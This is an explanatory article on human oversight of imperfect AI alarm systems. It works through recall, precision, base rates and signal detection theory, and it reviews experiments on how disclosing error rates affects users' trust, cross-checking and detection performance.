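# Telling users that an AI alarm makes mistakes: effects on trust and monitoring performance

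## What can an imperfect alarm tell you?

An alarm system classifies the state of a machine, a patient or a scene as normal or critical, and gives a signal when it finds a critical one. Examples include smoke detectors, collision warnings in cars, bedside monitors in hospitals and the software that marks suspicious bags on airport X-ray screens. Many newer systems use artificial intelligence (AI), meaning here that they have learned from past examples what a critical case looks like. All of these systems sometimes sound when nothing is wrong and sometimes stay silent when something is. A person therefore usually makes the final decision, and researchers have proposed telling that person how often the system errs, so that they rely on it neither too much nor too little. How much this could help depends on how much a person can learn from an alarm with known faults, and much of that can be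 worked out with arithmetic.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines such oversight as deliberately monitoring a system's operation and output and intervening when necessary to reduce a risk. It lists three aims, each harder than the one before: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and performing better together than the person or the system would alone. Someone who works with an alarm is mostly trying to detect its errors, and has to decide case by case whether to override the alarm.

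### The task and its four outcomes

Typically, one person monitors a long stream of cases with an alarm that classifies each one. Very often, a second task competes for the person's attention. The drone task in *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) is an example. Participants used a joystick to hold a drifting circle on a crosshair. Every ten seconds, four new photographs arrived, one of which might show a person, who counted as a threat. If the detector found a threat, a red alert appeared and a synthetic voice said "Danger". Participants could report the threat based on the alert alone or switch to the photographs and check for themselves. They could see only one display at a time, and each switch took half a second, during which the circle kept drifting.

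People need an alarm because checking photographs takes time. A person with unlimited time could look at every photograph and ignore the alarm.

A *critical event* is the thing the person is watching for: the threat, the tumour, the failing patient. Each case either is a critical event or is not, and the alarm either sounds or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. A *hit* is an alarm on a real event and a *miss* is silence on a real event. A *false alarm* is an alarm on a harmless case, and a *correct rejection* is silence on a harmless case. Suppose that 1,000 cases pass by and 100 of them are critical events, and that the alarm catches 90% of the events and also fires on 10% of the harmless cases:

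| | Critical event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 hits | 90 false alarms | 180 |
| Silence | 10 misses | 810 correct rejections | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

All the measures needed to judge an alarm can be calculated from this table by dividing a cell by its column or row total. Two use column totals. *Recall*, or the hit rate, is the share of critical events that the alarm catches (90 out of 100, or 90%). The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that set it off (90 out of 900, or 10%). The other two use row totals. *Precision*, which the literature on alarms usually calls positive predictive value, is the share of alarms that are real (90 out of 180, or 50%). The *negative predictive value* is the share of silent cases with no critical event (810 out of 820, or 98.8%).

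An alarm's false alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of its alarms that are false. This alarm goes off in 10% of harmless cases, which is its false alarm rate, yet half of its alarms are false. A user who sees a red light needs to know the share of alarms that are false. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) write that people who work with an alarm can form a more or less fair picture of how often it is right when it sounds and when it stays silent, but not of the underlying technical rates.

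### Why both kinds of error occur

Signal detection theory, the standard model of such decisions, starts from the fact that evidence is ambiguous. The alarm can be thought of as reducing everything it measures to one number for how suspicious a case looks. Critical events tend to produce high numbers and harmless cases low ones, but the two ranges overlap because some harmless bags look odd and some dangerous ones look ordinary. The alarm sounds whenever the number passes a threshold. Wherever the designer sets it, some harmless cases will lie above the threshold and some critical events below.

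The theory separates two properties of the alarm. *Sensitivity*, written d′, measures how far apart the two ranges lie, and so how well the system can tell events from non-events. The *criterion*, written c, measures how readily it sounds. If z stands for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, then

d′ = z(recall) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(recall) + z(false alarm rate)]

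The alarm in the table has a d′ of 2.56, and its criterion is 0 because its two error rates are equal. A better sensor or algorithm raises d′. Moving the threshold doesn't change d′ but trades one kind of error for the other. If the designer makes this alarm stricter by one unit of c, it catches 61 of the 100 events and gives 10 false alarms, so its recall falls to 61% and its precision rises to 86%. If the designer makes it more lenient by one unit instead, it catches 99 events but gives 350 false alarms, and its precision drops to 22%.

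Designers usually set a low threshold, because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a tracking task while an automated alert warned of aircraft on a conflicting course. Each run had 80 aircraft, 46 of them on a conflicting course. With a neutral threshold, the alert missed 10 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms. In a second experiment with a lower threshold, it missed 4 conflicts and gave 16 false alarms. Recall rose from 78% to 91%. An alarm became slightly weaker evidence of danger, as precision fell from 78% to 72%, but silence became better evidence of safety, as the negative predictive value rose from 71% to 82%.

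### The same alarm at different base rates

Precision depends heavily on the *base rate*, which is the share of all cases that are critical events, but d′ and c do not depend on it. The base rate, called prevalence in experiments on visual search, is 10% in the table above.

To see how it enters, write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false alarm rate. Out of N cases, bN are critical events, and the alarm catches rbN of them. The remaining (1 − b)N cases are harmless, and f(1 − b)N of those set it off. Precision is the number of hits divided by the number of all alarms, and N cancels:

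precision = rb / [rb + f(1 − b)]

This is Bayes' theorem, which turns the probability of an alarm given an event into the probability of an event given an alarm. The same steps give the negative predictive value, (1 − f)(1 − b) / [(1 − f)(1 − b) + (1 − r)b].

The rule is easier to use with odds. After the alarm sounds, the odds that a case is an event equal the odds beforehand multiplied by r/f. For this alarm, r/f is 90% divided by 10%, which is 9. At a base rate of 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the alarm makes them even, which gives the 50%. At a base rate of 1%, they start at 1 to 99 and rise to 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, so an event is still unlikely.

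Here is the table reworked for 1,000 cases at five base rates, with recall always 90% and the false alarm rate always 10%:

| Base rate | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Precision | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 180 | 20 | 80 | 720 | 69% | 97.3% |
| 10% | 90 | 10 | 90 | 810 | 50% | 98.8% |
| 5% | 45 | 5 | 95 | 855 | 32% | 99.4% |
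| 1% | 9 | 1 | 99 | 891 | 8.3% | 99.9% |

As events become rarer, the predictive value of an alarm falls and that of silence rises, even though the machine has not changed. The number of alarms falls much more slowly than the number of events. Between the first row and the last, events become fifty times rarer, but alarms drop only from 500 to 108.

Overall accuracy doesn't show these differences. In every row the alarm gives the right output in 900 cases out of 1,000, so a seller could truthfully call it 90% accurate in any of these settings. A device that never sounded would be 99% accurate in the last row.

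Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) applied this point to warnings for drivers in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Engineers had built sensors with high detection rates and low false alarm rates, but a collision is so unlikely on any ordinary stretch of road that most warnings from even these systems would be false. Two years earlier, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) had already observed in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have low precision because dangerous conditions are usually rare, and that operators therefore respond to their warnings slowly or not at all.

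Stanton and Baber, in *Comparing Verbal Media for alarm Handling*, cite a 1991 finding that as few as 1% of alarms in power generation and manufacturing were genuine. That figure is old, and it counts messages that merely confirmed an operator's action as not genuine, so it is not a clean estimate of precision. Wickens and Colcombe report that well over half of conflict alerts in air traffic control may be false.

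Better engineering can help, but the false alarm rate has to be very low when events are rare. For at least half of all alarms to be real, false alarms must not outnumber hits, so f(1 − b) can be no larger than rb. With recall at 90% and a base rate of 1%, the false alarm rate can be at most about 0.9%, rather than 10%. With one event in a thousand cases, the limit is about 0.09%. A stricter threshold raises precision but misses more events. The strict version of the alarm described above catches 61% of events and would reach a precision of about 35% at a base rate of 1%.

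Du and colleagues give a similar example, in which an airport detector recognises 95% of threats and stays silent for 95% of harmless bags. If 1% of bags contain a threat, an alarm is right 16% of the time. They infer that the officer need then check only 16 of every 100 bags that set off the alarm. This goes too far, because the officer doesn't know which 16 contain threats, and opening 16 at random would find only two or three of them. An officer who knows that the alarm has low precision can conclude that a typical alarm is probably false, but not which alarms to doubt.

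The base rate can also depend on the operator, whose skill affects how often things go wrong in a plant or a vehicle. Meyer and Bitan (2002), in *Why better operators receive worse warnings*, show that good operators lower the predictive value of their warnings by preventing critical events. The alarm in the table has a precision of 50% for an operator who lets 10% of cases become critical, but 8.3% for a more skilled operator who lets only 1% become critical. A single precision figure on the alarm's label would therefore be wrong for at least one of them.

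This matters when reading experiments, because laboratories rarely reproduce real base rates. In the first run of Wickens and Colcombe's experiment, 46 of 80 aircraft were on a conflicting course. If only one aircraft in a hundred had been in conflict, an alert with the same recall and false alarm rate would have had a precision of under 3% instead of 78%. Some researchers vary the base rate on purpose. In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey took one detector, with a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40%, and obtained precisions from 10% to 90% by changing the base rate from 5% to 80%. This method needs only one detector, but it changes precision and base rate together. A participant whose alarms were usually right was also working in a plant where four containers in five were faulty, and might have reported faults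 readily for that reason alone.

### Acting on an alarm and acting on silence

Since an alarm and a silence carry different amounts of information, a person can reasonably treat them differently. Joachim Meyer, an engineering psychologist, suggested in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) that users' trust in a warning system may have two dimensions. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, he developed this idea by distinguishing two forms of response. *Compliance* means acting on an alarm, as when an operator stops the line or a pilot changes course. *Reliance* means taking no action as long as no alarm sounds. Many papers follow him, but "reliance" also has the general meaning of letting a system's output determine what one does, so *reliance on silence* is a clearer name for the narrow sense.

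A purely rational user would let precision determine how much they comply with the alarm and negative predictive value determine how much they rely on its silence. At a base rate of 1%, they would comply rather little with the example alarm and rely almost completely on its silence. Manzey and colleagues found earlier research divided on whether people treat the two separately. Some experiments fit the idea that false alarms mainly affect compliance and misses mainly affect reliance on silence. In others, false alarms reduced both, as though people who had seen them also stopped believing the system when it was quiet. Compliance and reliance on silence are distinct behaviours, but it remains open how separate they are in the mind.

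A person can only follow or ignore some alarms, because there is nothing else to consult. This is true for a pilot who gets an in-flight icing alert, or a guard who gets a signal from a remote smoke detector. In other cases the person can *cross-check*, which means looking at the underlying evidence before accepting an alarm or a silence. Manzey and colleagues describe this decision as having two stages. The person first judges whether the alarm is so likely to be right, or so likely to be wrong, that it needs no checking. If it is neither, the person makes the effort to check. They therefore expected the most cross-checking when precision is 50%, and less towards either end, because an alarm that is wrong nine times in ten leaves no more uncertainty than one that is right nine times in ten. This prediction is based only on uncertainty. If a missed event could kill someone, a 10% chance that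 the alarm is real may well be enough reason to check.

Cross-checking also allows the person and the alarm together to do better than the alarm alone, so we need to say whether recall and precision refer to the alarm or the team. Take the 1,000 cases with 100 events again. A person who complies with every alarm and relies on every silence reproduces the alarm's own results, a recall of 90% and a precision of 50%. If the person instead checks all 180 alarms without error and reports only the real events, the team's precision rises to 100%. Its recall stays at 90%, because the other ten events are among the 820 silent cases. To find them, someone has to search cases where the alarm gave no reason to look, and only one in 82 of those contains an event, or one in 892 at a base rate of 1%.

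### Trust, and what it means to calibrate it

An observer can count how often operators comply with an alarm or rely on its silence, but can't count trust in the same way. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that a human or machine will help them achieve their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about the system shape this attitude, which shapes an intention, which leads to behaviour if circumstances permit. They write that trust therefore guides reliance without completely determining it. For example, an operator may trust an aid but have no time to engage it, or find that doing so takes too much effort to be worthwhile.

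People's stated trust in an automated system does not always match how they use it. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) reviews cases in which people reported high trust in a system but chose to work by hand, and others in which people under a heavy workload went along with a poor system that they said they did not trust. Wiczorek and Manzey tested the link between trust and behaviour with 56 participants, who supervised a simulated chemical plant and could not cross-check its alarms. The more precise participants believed the alarms to be, the more often they acted on them. But their trust ratings were lowest when half the alarms were false and somewhat higher at both ends of the range, even where nine in ten were false. Trust did not statistically mediate the effect of perceived precision on behaviour. Wiczorek and Manzey suspect that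 participants were rating how predictable the alarms were, and an alarm that is nearly always wrong is quite predictable. With ten to twelve people in each group and a single rating scale, the experiment cannot show that trust never matters, but it gives a good reason not to use trust questionnaire scores as a measure of what people do, still less of how many events they catch.

*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable the system is. The idea goes back to Bonnie Muir, who wrote in 1987 that a supervisor must learn to set trust at a level corresponding to the machine's trustworthiness and then use the machine accordingly (quoted in Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022, *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*). Wischnewski et al. (2023) describe it as a match between perceived and actual trustworthiness. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities *overtrust*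 and trust that falls short of them *distrust*. They also define *resolution*, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and *specificity*, which is how far it attaches to a particular part or function of the system instead of to the whole.

When the definition is applied to alarms, trust has to match reliability in the conditions of use. The base-rate table shows that when the example alarm sounds, it is right 90% of the time in one setting and 8.3% of the time in another, so no single level of trust suits it everywhere. Trust also has to be specific. At a base rate of 1%, a person with well-calibrated trust would doubt most of the alarms and believe nearly all of the silences, and one overall rating of "trust in the system" cannot capture that difference.

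### Three kinds of disclosure

*Disclosure* here means telling users about the system's errors, and it comes in three kinds that carry very different amounts of information.

A **general warning** tells users that the system makes mistakes but gives no figures. Wickens and Colcombe, for example, told their student pilots that the automation was not perfect and might miss some conflicts and flag some harmless aircraft. Many experimenters routinely include such a warning in their instructions, so their "uninformed" comparison group has already been told that the system makes mistakes.

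A **stated error rate** is a figure for how often the alarm is wrong or, equivalently, how often it is right. Du and colleagues sort these figures into three types. The first is the overall likelihood of success, which is the share of all outputs that are right. The second is the predictive values, which are precision and the negative predictive value. The third is the hit rate together with the correct rejection rate, the share of harmless cases in which the alarm stays silent. For the alarm with 100 events in 1,000 cases, a truthful notice of the first type would give 90%, the second 50% for alarms and 98.8% for silences, and the third 90% for both rates. If the base rate falls to 1%, only the predictive values change, to 8.3% and 99.9%. Users given the hit rate and the correct rejection rate can work out the chance that an alarm is real only if they know the base rate and apply Bayes'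 theorem, and people tend to neglect base rates even when they have them.

Every stated rate is an average over many cases, so it is of limited use in judging a single one. Cancro and colleagues point out that knowing a system was 99% accurate in testing does not help anyone decide whether the present case is the one in a hundred it gets wrong. The test figure may not even apply if the present case is unlike those tested.

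**Showing certainty with each alarm** is an attempt to fill that gap. The system might display a percentage beside its verdict or use graded signals. Wickens and Colcombe also tested a graded alert, with red for a predicted conflict and amber for "maybe". In their table of counts for the neutral threshold, 30 of the 37 red alerts (81%) and 10 of the 21 amber alerts (48%) were real conflicts. The plain two-state alert had a single rate of 78%, so the colours gave pilots some information about which alerts to doubt. They did not improve the detector's ability to tell a conflict from a near miss, since amber only marked aircraft that would pass right at the edge of the three-mile limit or one mile outside it.

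The word "confidence" can mean different things. Cancro and colleagues found that one group of researchers used it for a system's past record on similar cases, and another for how closely the present case resembled the system's training data. They also note that high confidence is useless when the input lies far outside that data.

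## How do people treat alarms whose reliability they have not been told?

People who hear nothing about an alarm's errors often expect too much of it. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students at Cameron University looked at slides of terrain and said whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier, with advice from an automated aid. At first the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After watching it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless they had been told why it might err.

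The sharp drop makes sense if people start out expecting near perfection. Someone who expects an aid to be right 99% of the time should see two or more errors in ten cases only about four times in a thousand, so two errors look like proof that the aid is broken. The same two errors give little reason to change their mind to someone who expects 90% accuracy, because they should see that many errors or more about one time in four.

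### Crying wolf and probability matching

After many false alarms, people respond to alarms more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the *cry-wolf effect*. In the experiment by Getty and colleagues, people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were real, and mostly slowly when 25% were real, the lowest share tested.

Most people keep responding to at least some alarms. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About 90% of the students responded to about the share of alarms they expected to be true, a pattern called *probability matching*. The rest responded to all the alarms or to none.

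Matching, which means acting on the same share of alarms as are real, is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell real alarms from false ones. If a share p of alarms is real, acting on all of them is right p of the time. Someone who matches is right p² + (1 − p)² of the time, because they act on a real alarm with probability p² and ignore a false one with probability (1 − p)². At a precision of 75%, matching is right 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% for acting on every alarm. At a precision of 25%, matching is also right 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% for ignoring every alarm.

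Matching also doesn't improve the team's precision. The alarm in the table of 1,000 cases sounds 180 times, and half of those alarms are correct. A user who acts on a random half of them reports about 45 real events and 45 harmless cases. The team's precision is still 50%, but its recall falls from 90% to 45%. Ignoring alarms raises precision only if the user has some way to tell which ones are false.

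### Four experiments in a simulated chemical plant

Manzey and colleagues studied these strategies in four experiments with 256 participants. Containers of a chemical passed through a control station, where an alarm showed red for a faulty product and green for a good one. Participants had five seconds to send each container for rework or let it pass, while also doing mental arithmetic to order supplies. The alarm was the detector Wiczorek and Manzey used, with a recall of 80%. Five groups worked at different base rates of faulty products, which gave the alarm precisions of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Participants earned two points for each correct decision and lost two for each miss or false alarm.

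The experimenters warned these participants that the alarm was imperfect and gave them 100 practice containers, with a buzzer after every wrong decision. The participants then saw a table of the alarm's true hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. The experiments are therefore a baseline for how informed people use alarms, but not for how uninformed people do. If these participants used the alarm badly, a lack of information about its error rates was not the reason.

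The participants in Experiment 1 were the same 56 people whose trust ratings Wiczorek and Manzey analysed, and they had no way to check an alarm. The table sorts them by what they did in the second half of the experiment, where "nearly all" means at least 90% of alarms:

| Precision | Base rate | Negative predictive value | Ignored nearly all alarms | Mixed | Acted on nearly all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
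| 10% | 5% | 98% | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 30% | 18% | 93% | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 50% | 33% | 86% | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 70% | 54% | 72% | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 90% | 81% | 41% | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In the groups where at most half of the alarms were real, 19 of the 35 people had extreme response rates, either very high or very low. Averaging them with people who used a mixed strategy made the response rates look like almost perfect probability matching. Even the people with a mixed strategy tended to act on more alarms than matching would predict: 20% when 10% were real, and 66% when half were real.

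Ignoring alarms with a precision below 50% scored best under this scheme and left more time for the arithmetic. But a participant who let every container pass would have caught no faults, despite being right 95% of the time at a base rate of 5%. If a miss had been penalized ten times as heavily as a false alarm, acting on every alarm would have scored better than ignoring them all at any precision above about 9%. Manzey and colleagues conclude that where misses are much worse than false alarms and nobody can check whether an alarm is correct, operators should have binding orders to respond to every alarm, as pilots do with the collision-avoidance system in airliners.

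The other three experiments let participants cross-check alarms. In Experiment 2, 80 students could open an image of a container that showed for certain whether it was faulty, but this took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do arithmetic. At 90% precision, participants mostly acted on alarms without checking, which fit the prediction that checking would peak at a precision of 50%. Contrary to that prediction, participants still checked almost all alarms when nine in ten were false, and nobody in the two groups with the lowest precision ignored nearly all of them.

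Being able to check thus almost eliminated the cry-wolf effect. Oddly, participants made the right decision about alarms 98% of the time when the alarm's precision was 10%, but only 82% of the time when it was 70%, because those with the more precise alarm more often acted without checking. Checking took time from the other task. In the three groups with precisions of 50% or less, participants completed an average of 61 orders, compared with 75 in Experiment 1.

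Participants would accept a 10% risk of a false alarm but not a 10% risk of a miss, although they lost two points for either. The story about a chemical plant may have made misses feel more serious. Manzey and colleagues also suggest that people may forgive themselves more easily for wrongly following a machine than for wrongly ignoring it.

In Experiment 3, 60 students had to take two readings for each check, which nearly doubled its duration to about 14 seconds. They checked somewhat less at every precision, but the pattern stayed the same. Experiment 4, with another 60 students, went back to the shorter check and added a third task, exchanging coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order. At a precision of 10%, participants ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 people in that group ignored more than 90% of them. At 70% and 90%, participants mostly acted without checking.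 Adding a task evidently did more to bring back the cry-wolf effect than slowing each check.

These findings come from experiments on small groups of students, in which checks were never wrong and responding took only a click. In a real plant, acting on an alarm can take a lot of work, so the experiments may overstate how readily people comply with precise alarms.

### Do people keep checking?

Manzey and colleagues call the evidence a user can consult to check an alarm *alarm validity information*. A 2003 review by James Bliss, which they cite, found that 0% to 12% of participants gave all-or-nothing responses when this information was available, and up to 52% did when it was not. Later work suggests that people with access to it can still move towards all-or-nothing responses.

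In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang gave 41 students 100 rounds of the drone task that Du and colleagues used, in which the students could switch to the photographs to check for threats. Unlike Manzey's participants, these students received no figures on the alarm's reliability, but they saw their results after each round. The alarm was right 70% of the time when it sounded and 84% of the time when it was silent. Over the experiment, the share of alarms that students acted on without checking rose from 29% to 54%, and the share of silences they accepted without checking rose from 44% to 65%.

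Here too the averages moved towards the alarm's own figures, but individual students differed widely. In the last 25 rounds, 16 students acted on more than 90% of alarms without checking them, and 15 did so on fewer than 10%. Schuler and Yang call the second pattern "extreme disuse", but their measure doesn't separate students who ignored the alarms from those who carefully checked every one. As students checked less, their scores for detecting threats barely changed (from 102 to 99), while their tracking scores rose from 156 to 202. Practice probably explains some of that gain, but students also spent more of their time on the tracking display.

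*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) is a meta-analysis of published experiments. As precision (the share of alarms that are correct) rose, people more often acted on alarms without checking. As the negative predictive value (the share of silences that are correct) rose, they more often accepted silences. They cross-checked more when the automation performed worse, which fits the heavy checking of imprecise alarms in Manzey's second experiment better than it fits a peak in checking at 50% precision. Checking seemed to depend more on the reliability of silences than on that of alarms, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.08).

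### Complacency about silence

When an alarm catches nearly everything, people have little reason to look for what it misses. *Complacency* means looking less than they should. In Manzey's second experiment, the group whose alarm was correct in 98% of its silences checked almost none of them. Their decisions about alarms were nearly perfect, but without checking silences they could catch no more than the 80% of faults that the alarm caught.

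Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey measured this more directly in *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*. They had 65 engineering students do three tasks at once in a flight simulation, including watching four engine gauges for malfunctions. There were 16 malfunctions every ten minutes. One group had no alarm. The other four groups had an alarm that missed one, two, four or five of the 16 malfunctions, respectively, which the students had to find themselves.

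Students with the worst alarm found 75% of the malfunctions that it missed. This fell to 71%, 58% and 51% as the alarms got better. The differences were not statistically significant, and there was little data for the best alarm, which missed only three malfunctions per student in half an hour, so its 51% is 20 out of 39. The eye-tracking results fit the same pattern, however. Students with the two best alarms spent relatively little time looking at the gauges, while those with the worst alarm looked at them about as much as students who had no alarm.

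Assuming students responded to every alert, they and the alarm together caught more malfunctions with the best alarm (about 97%) than with the worst (about 92%). Looking at the gauges less also left more attention for other tasks. A low catch rate for malfunctions the alarm missed is therefore not enough to show complacency, because people are complacent only if they check less than the risk justifies. Onnasch and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people did monitor highly reliable systems less than they should have. The danger is greatest where a single miss has severe consequences, and people tend to overlook rare targets even when they search without an aid.

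### Are false alarms worse than misses?

Manzey's first experiment suggests that people treat alarms and silences separately. In the three groups where at least 86% of silences were correct, everyone relied on silence, although the precision of the alarms ranged from 10% to 50%. But because the base rate differed between groups, the people who got the most false alarms also had the most reliable silences. Any effect of errors in one on reliance on the other would therefore have been hard to see, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the experiments to detect it.

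Experiments that varied false alarms and misses separately have given mixed results on whether compliance with alarms and reliance on silence are separate responses. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked the gaze of people flying simulated drones with a monitoring aid that was 60% reliable and prone either to false alerts or to misses. Their results were consistent with separate responses. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found instead that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, whereas misses reduced only reliance. Manzey and colleagues also count Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, among those who found that false alarms affect both. In other work, each kind of error affected both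 responses, but false alarms mainly affected compliance and misses mainly affected reliance. On balance, the two responses are partly separate, and false alarms are more likely than misses to affect both. One plausible reason is that everyone notices a false alarm but notices a miss only if they happen to be looking.

This doesn't mean that designers should prefer misses. When Wickens and Colcombe lowered the threshold of their cockpit alert, which meant more false alarms but fewer misses, pilots told conflicts from near misses much better (d′ rose from 1.89 to 3.38), and their tracking error fell by about a tenth. In some conditions they responded about a second more slowly, a mild cry-wolf effect. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large gain, and they compared two different groups of 12 pilots. They also warn against extending the result to rarer events. More than 70%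 of their alerts were real even at the lower threshold, and an alert that is usually false could provoke a much stronger cry-wolf effect.

### Can people learn an alarm's reliability from experience?

People can form a fairly good idea of an alarm's reliability if they find out when it was wrong. Wiczorek and Manzey asked participants to estimate their alarm's precision after 100 practice containers, before giving them any figures. The estimates followed the true precision closely, but were too high for the alarm that was right 10% of the time and too low for those that were right 70% and 90% of the time. Students in a study by Onnasch and colleagues also underestimated the better alarms, estimating that the one that caught 94% of malfunctions caught 87%. Experience alone could therefore leave people somewhat too sceptical of a good alarm.

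Knowing roughly how good an alarm is does not guarantee using it well. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) tested whether feedback helps in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. Eighty students in Tel Aviv judged whether products were faulty from the length of bars on a screen. Half of the products were faulty. On their own, the students reached a d′ of 1.79. Half of them then worked with a good aid, which had a d′ of 2.6 and red and green signals that were each right 90% of the time. The other half had a poor aid, with a d′ of 1.05 and signals that were right 70% of the time. Everyone practised with their aid for 80 trials and learned after each one whether their decision was right. In the next 200 trials, only half of each group still got this feedback.

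| | Good aid | Poor aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid alone | 2.6 | 1.05 |
| Student and aid, no further feedback | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Student and aid, continued feedback | 2.5 | 1.6 |

With the good aid and no further feedback, students did not do significantly better than they had alone, even though following every signal would have given them a d′ of 2.6. Continued feedback raised their d′ to 2.5. With a neutral criterion, that means a recall of about 89% instead of 84%. Precision rises by the same amount because half the products were faulty. With the poor aid, students did worse than they had alone, and feedback made no difference.

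The details do not support the explanation that feedback taught people how far to trust the aid. Trust ratings at the end were about the same with and without feedback. Feedback also made students follow their aid more closely overall, and this effect did not differ significantly between good and poor aids. Following an aid more closely helps when the aid is better than the person, but it isn't calibrated trust, because students with the poor aid should have given its signals less weight.

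Wiczorek and Meyer expected people to compare their trust in the aid with their confidence in themselves and rely on whichever was higher. But students' self-confidence was unrelated to how much they used the aid. Trust after practice did correlate with reliance on the aid's silence and with later performance (r = 0.31 and 0.32), but students with the good aid both trusted it more and performed better, so the aid's quality could account for much of these correlations. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat the work as a joint effort. They let a poor aid influence their decisions out of something like politeness, and overrule a good one because they feel they ought to contribute. If so, telling people the aid's reliability accurately would not be enough to correct them. They would also need to know how it compares with their own.

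These experiments gave people unusually good conditions for learning. Half of the products in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment were faulty, and feedback was immediate. At a base rate of 1%, the example alarm from the table sounds about 108 times in 1,000 cases, so a user who checks it will soon learn that most of its alarms are false. It also misses one event in those 1,000 cases, which the user may never discover without checking the cases where the alarm stayed silent.

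## How could knowing about errors change recall and precision?

Telling users that an alarm makes mistakes doesn't change which cases set it off, so recall and precision can change only if the users act differently. They may carry on as before, or they may ignore some alarms, check alarms before acting on them, or also check cases where the alarm stayed silent.

The earlier table of 1,000 cases can illustrate how each response would affect recall and precision. It has 100 critical events, 90 of which the alarm catches, and 90 false alarms. Suppose that a person who checks a case accepts 90% of real events and 10% of harmless cases, the same rates as the alarm. Suppose also that their errors are independent of the alarm's, so they are no more likely to accept a false alarm than any other harmless case.

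### Four responses and what they cost

A person who keeps following every alarm does not need to check any of them and gets the alarm's own recall of 90% and precision of 50%.

A person who becomes suspicious of the alarms but has no way to check them can only ignore some at random. As with probability matching, ignoring half of them this way cuts recall to 45% and leaves precision at 50%.

Checking every alarm takes 180 checks. The person accepts 81 (90%) of the 90 alarms for real events and 9 (10%) of the 90 false alarms. Precision rises to 90%, because 81 of the 90 accepted alarms are real, but recall falls to 81%, because the person wrongly overrules nine correct alarms. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) cites research on visual inspection in which people who kept searching for themselves often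 contradicted the system when it was right.

Someone who completely distrusts the alarm might ignore it and check all 1,000 cases themselves. They would identify 90 of the 100 events but also mistake 90 of the 900 harmless cases for events, for a recall of 90% and a precision of 50%. They would get the same recall and precision without an alarm, or by following every alarm without checking.

Checking silent cases is more useful if the person also uses the information from the alarm. One way is to report every alarm and search only the 820 silent cases, which finds nine of the ten missed events but adds 81 false reports. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, recommend another way, which is to check everything but require less evidence after an alarm and more after a silence. An alarm here multiplies the odds of an event by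 nine and a silence divides them by nine, so the person should adjust their standard of evidence by the same factor. If the evidence is normally distributed and the person's standard is otherwise neutral, they catch 95 events and make 43 false reports.

| Response | Checks | Real events reported | Harmless cases reported | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every alarm | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90% | 50% |
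| Ignore half the alarms at random | 0 | 45 | 45 | 45% | 50% |
| Check every alarm | 180 | 81 | 9 | 81% | 90% |
| Check every case, use only own judgement | 1,000 | 90 | 90 | 90% | 50% |
| Follow every alarm, check every silence | 820 | 99 | 171 | 99% | 37% |
| Check every case, weigh both judgements | 1,000 | 95 | 43 | 95% | 69% |

Distrust alone therefore lowers recall without raising precision. To do better, the person needs evidence and time to inspect it. If each check took eight seconds, for example, checking every alarm would take 24 minutes and checking every case more than two hours. Gaube and colleagues similarly argue that oversight in general requires accessible, observable and timely cues that reveal a problem, and a person able to notice them.

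The effect of disclosure also depends on how the person was responding to alarms before. Someone who had been ignoring half of them might learn that they are more accurate than they seemed and start following them all, which would raise recall from 45% to 90%. Someone who had been checking every alarm might learn the same thing and start following them all without checking. Their recall would rise from 81% to 90%, but their precision would fall from 90% to 50%.

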